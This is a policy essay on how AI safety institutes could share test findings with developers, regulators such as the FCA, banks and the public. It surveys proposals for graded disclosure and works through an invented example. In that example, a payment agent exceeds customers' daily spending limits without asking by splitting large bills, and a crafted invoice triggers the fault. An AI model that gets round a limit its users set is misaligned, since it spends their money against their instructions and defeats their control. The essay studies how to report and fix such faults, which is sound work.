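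American records law supports this distinction, because Exemption 4 covers commercial information only if the government "obtained" it from someone else. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could not use the exemption to withhold details of its emergency loans to banks. The information described its own lending decisions, so it had not come from the borrowers.

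An institute's finding can still contain somebody else's secret. If testers used the developer's design document to find the filter's weak point, describing their method might reveal the design. They would need to remove that part of the finding and keep the score.

An access agreement that defines "confidential information" to include all test results gives the company protection that trade-secret law probably would not. AISI should therefore refuse such clauses, and its agreements should state before each test that AISI owns the results and may share them.

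## Proposals for graded disclosure, applied to one finding

Graded disclosure gives different recipients different amounts of detail about the same finding. For instance, a regulator might see how testers ran a test, while the public reads a one-paragraph warning. Researchers have proposed several such schemes since 2024. The schemes differ most on test results, which are the main information an institute has to offer.

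### Sharing between institutes

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that the British and American institutes could share with the other members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share, for example because it would build trust or agreement on standards, then asks whether it could include sensitive proprietary material and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

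If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should hold it back for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

| Class | Thurnherr's name for it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by default | "No Brainers" | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
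| Judged case by case | "Gray Area" | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, early research findings, forecasts of models' abilities |
| Only with high trust | "High Trust" | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

The class can depend on when information is shared and in how much detail. A test result belongs in the third class before the model's release and in the second afterwards, when sharing it is less likely to damage relations with the developer. A full report of a cyberattack on an AI company might show others how to steal a model, but a brief one might be safe to share.

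The scheme sorts information by broad category, so one secret paragraph could keep an otherwise useful report from being shared. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories need splitting. Judging each passage separately, as the European Medicines Agency does, would avoid much of the problem.

The scheme also suits sharing with other institutes better than sharing with regulators. It counts trust, consensus and shared expertise as benefits, but a financial regulator has a stronger claim to the information, because people may lose money if it doesn't know about a fault. The scheme is cautious partly because institutes depend on companies' goodwill, which Thurnherr expects to matter less if institutes gain the power to compel information.

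### Sharing with regulators, companies and the public

Two proposals from 2024 cover a wider range of recipients. The first, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), would have developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. All three would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but only governments would learn how a company trained its model. An incident report to a rival would describe what the system did but omit its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

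The second proposal copies the way security researchers report software flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and proposed a central US office to collect evidence of dangerous abilities in AI models. The office would pass serious reports to "defenders" before the public heard of them. Defenders might be the agency that protects power grids, an AI company with a similar model, or a firm that makes DNA to order.

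The two proposals differ on training methods. Kolt and colleagues would disclose them to governments, while O'Brien and colleagues would keep architecture, datasets and training techniques out of the reports because they are commercially sensitive and thieves might target them. The second rule is better for a sector regulator, since a bank inspector has no use for a description of a training run, but an institute trying to break a safeguard may need those details.

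Neither proposal gives the public a regular report. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) offers the public slightly more. Developers would have to register advanced models with the government before release. The entries would include test results, but only approved officials could read them. Everyone else could check whether a model was on the register, and firms that used an unregistered one could face fines. A bank could therefore confirm that its model was registered but not whether the model made mistakes with money, and the bank would learn more even from a public register of test dates.

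In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models, which trace the steps from an AI system's dangerous ability to harm and estimate how likely each step is. Participants wanted to share general conclusions widely and reserve detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Each recipient's legal mandate and security clearance could determine what it saw. Some participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who disclosed a danger before a fix existed.

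The participants suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. For example, if a bank learns that a fraud depends on an AI agent reading unchecked invoices, it can start checking invoices without knowing how often the fraud succeeds. But Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks and leave the design of the tiers to future research, so their report doesn't establish what a bank should be told about an ordinary fault.

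AI companies have also promised graded disclosure. In its framework, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its test results without sensitive details, and to notify a government body if a model needed protections above a set level. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 90% for sharing results but only 50% for having outsiders repeat the tests, because it did not require outside replication.

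### Details that help an attacker

An information hazard is a detail that someone could use to cause harm, regardless of who owns it. Kolt and colleagues list information hazards and the loss of commercial secrets as separate problems. McKernon and colleagues also separate them, but count capability test results among the hazards because they could show a malicious person how to misuse a model.

That is too broad for most results. A failure rate shows only that an attack might be possible, not how to carry it out, as a working attack does. Thurnherr points out that even knowing an attack might be possible can be dangerous, because a forecast that a model could help with a crime may encourage a criminal to seek access to it. For everyday faults, though, the greater danger is usually that users don't know about them.

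Trade secrets and information hazards need separate rules because the rules protect different people. A developer can agree to the release of its own trade secret, but not for the people an attack would hurt. A rival developer should not see the trade secret, but it may need the attack to check its own model. The attack may still work on other companies' models after the first developer repairs its own, so the institute should test those models before publishing the attack.

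### An invented example: the agent that overspends

Suppose several British banks offer business customers an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices, and all the banks use the same developer's model. A customer sets a daily limit of £5,000, and the agent is supposed to ask before going over it.

The institute gives the agent 200 sets of ordinary invoices, each adding up to more than the limit. In 6 of the 200 runs, the agent exceeds the limit without asking, each time by splitting a large bill into smaller payments. The rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. At that rate, the agent would overspend about 300 times in 10,000 similar tasks, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 640.

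The testers then write an invoice designed to trigger the fault, and the agent overspends in 34 of 40 further runs. The invoice's wording is an information hazard.

If Parliament gave the institute a duty to warn users and a legal gateway for sharing information with the FCA, which supervises the banks, the institute could share the finding over one working week.

| Recipient | What it receives | Purpose | When | What the institute removes |
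|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Records of the six failed runs, the test conditions and the designed invoice | To repair the model | Day 1 | The other 194 tasks, which the institute wants to reuse |
| FCA | Model version, 6 in 200, the interval, the test conditions and a description of the fault | To check the banks' controls | Day 1, as a provisional finding | The designed invoice's wording and the developer's engineering details |
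| Banks using the model | The same figures, signs of the fault and a temporary remedy | To protect customers' money | Day 2 | The same material, plus the records of individual runs |
| Public | Model's name and version, 6 in 200, the interval, a plain description and the developer's reply | To let customers question their bank or stop using the agent | Day 5 | The same material as for the banks |

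The institute tells the banks before the public because even the 3% figure could help a fraudster willing to send hundreds of invoices and wait for a few to succeed. Three days should be enough for most banks to enforce the daily total in their own payment software. If customers were already losing money, the institute should warn everyone at once.

The institute may not know which banks use the model, and the developer may regard its customer list as confidential. So the law could require the developer to forward the institute's warning to its customers, unchanged, within a day. Leaving this to the FCA would be riskier, because its secrecy rule might prevent it from passing on the report.

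The FCA needs the total number of runs because six failures would be 30% of 20 runs but only 0.3% of 2,000. It also needs the test conditions to judge whether the test resembled the service that banks sell. If the testers had told the agent to pay every bill whatever the consequences, the 3% failure rate would be a poor guide to what happens in customers' accounts.

As in the lending example, the FCA would seldom need the training method and would need the model's weights even less. It can ask each bank to put similar invoices through its own system, whereas running the weights would take specialist staff and hardware. The training method might explain why the agent splits bills, but the developer has to make the repair. A test of whether disclosure is necessary for its purpose, like the one in section 244 of the Enterprise Act, would normally keep both the method and the weights out of the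 report. The developer's trade-secret claims over them are also among its strongest. If the FCA suspected that other models had the same fault, it could ask the institute to test them.

### Checking the developer's promise

Now suppose the developer had published a promise to fix any fault of this kind before release. The institute had tested an earlier version on 2 March, found 9 failures in 200 runs, and told the developer the next day. The developer released the model on 6 April. The 6 failures in 200 runs come from a test of the released version later that month.

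The drop from 9 to 6 is weak evidence of a partial repair, because a difference at least this large would appear about half the time even if the true rate had not changed. But the second test shows that the fault was still there.

| Question | Evidence of a breach | Evidence against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer promise? | The wording in force on 6 April covers spending limits | The wording covers only "severe" faults, or the developer published it later |
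| Did the developer know about the fault? | The institute's dated message of 3 March | The message described a different fault |
| Did customers receive the faulty version? | The version on sale matches the one that failed | The institute tested a version that customers never received |
| Had the developer fixed the fault? | The agent still overspends as customers use it | A separate safeguard stops the payments |

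The last row contains the developer's best defence. The developer may have left the model unchanged and added a separate program that blocks payments over the limit. If the institute tested the model without that program, customers might never experience the fault, and the developer could reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

The developer should therefore be able to respond before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The developer sees the draft report and has a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator keeps editorial control, so the developer can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator also tells readers if a redaction affects the conclusions.

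The institute could use a similar procedure, but it should make the final decision on redactions itself. In the example, the developer has until the end of day 4 to reply, and it tells the institute about the blocking program. The testers repeat the six failed tasks with the program switched on. If the program stops all six, the institute should say so in the public notice, warn banks not to switch the program off, and not suggest that the developer broke its promise. If the program checks each payment but not the daily total, the split payments may still get through, in which case the developer's reply would have strengthened the case against it.

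No British regulator could impose a penalty just for breaking the promise. The FCA could act against a bank that failed to control its payments, and could use the institute's finding to do so unless a use restriction prevented it. The main sanction for breaking the promise would be publicity. To judge the breach, the public would need the promise's wording, the dates of the warning and the release, and the results of both tests.

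### Leaks and excessive redaction

Every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If the institute sent the designed invoice to 40 banks, and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. This is a good reason to give the banks a remedy instead of the invoice.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied such risks for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They rate test data and results as high risk for accidental exposure and medium risk for helping someone get past a model's safeguards, although they consider access to this material less dangerous overall than most other kinds of access. These ratings rely largely on expert judgement, since companies disclose few incidents. In one known case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in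 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

The RUSI study, which Google supported, is about outside evaluators, but its main precautions would also suit regulators. Only people who need the information should have access, their access should expire automatically, and they should have to report any breach. An FCA specialist who needed the designed invoice could read it on the institute's computers without taking a copy.

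Fear of leaks can also make officials redact too much. Before approving a redaction, the institute should check whether the recipient could still use the disclosure for its intended purpose. A bank needs at least the model's version, a description of the fault and the remedy.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests that would make some omissions easier to notice. Testers would state which version they tested, who received the results at each stage, and what restrictions limited publication. They would also address the risk that someone had left unfavourable tests unreported. The format also mentions cryptographic commitments. The institute could use one by publishing a short code calculated from the full report. If the full text came out years later, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the report since the code was published.

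### Model updates and overstretched regulators

If the developer releases a new version three weeks after the public notice, the 3% figure will no longer describe the product that most customers use, but some banks may still be running the old version. The institute should keep the notice online, mark clearly which version it covers, and add the new version's result when it is available.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their register entries twice a year, which is too slow for this purpose. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally preferred updates after real changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack. Any update that changes how the payment agent handles money should lead to a new test. The institute could require the developer to run the test, and the institute could then check a sample of the results.

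If the new version overspent in none of 200 runs, the 95% interval for its overspending rate would still extend to about 1.9%. The institute could say that it had not found the fault again, but it would need many more runs to show that the fault had become rare.

Regulators may also lack the staff to read the reports. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have the technical skill to understand a report and the resources and authority to act on it. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their central office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or up to about 67 per person annually. The estimate assumes an American staffing cost of $400,000 per person. It covers sorting reports and checking compliance, and leaves any investigation to other agencies.

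If a dozen British regulators each set up an office of that size, they would need 180 people in total. It would be cheaper for one team at the institute to sort the findings and send each regulator only those that affect its field, with a one-page summary and the name of a specialist to call. The FCA's summary of the payment agent finding could include a question that any bank supervisor could ask without training in AI, such as whether the bank's own software enforces the customer's daily limit or the bank relies on the agent to obey it.
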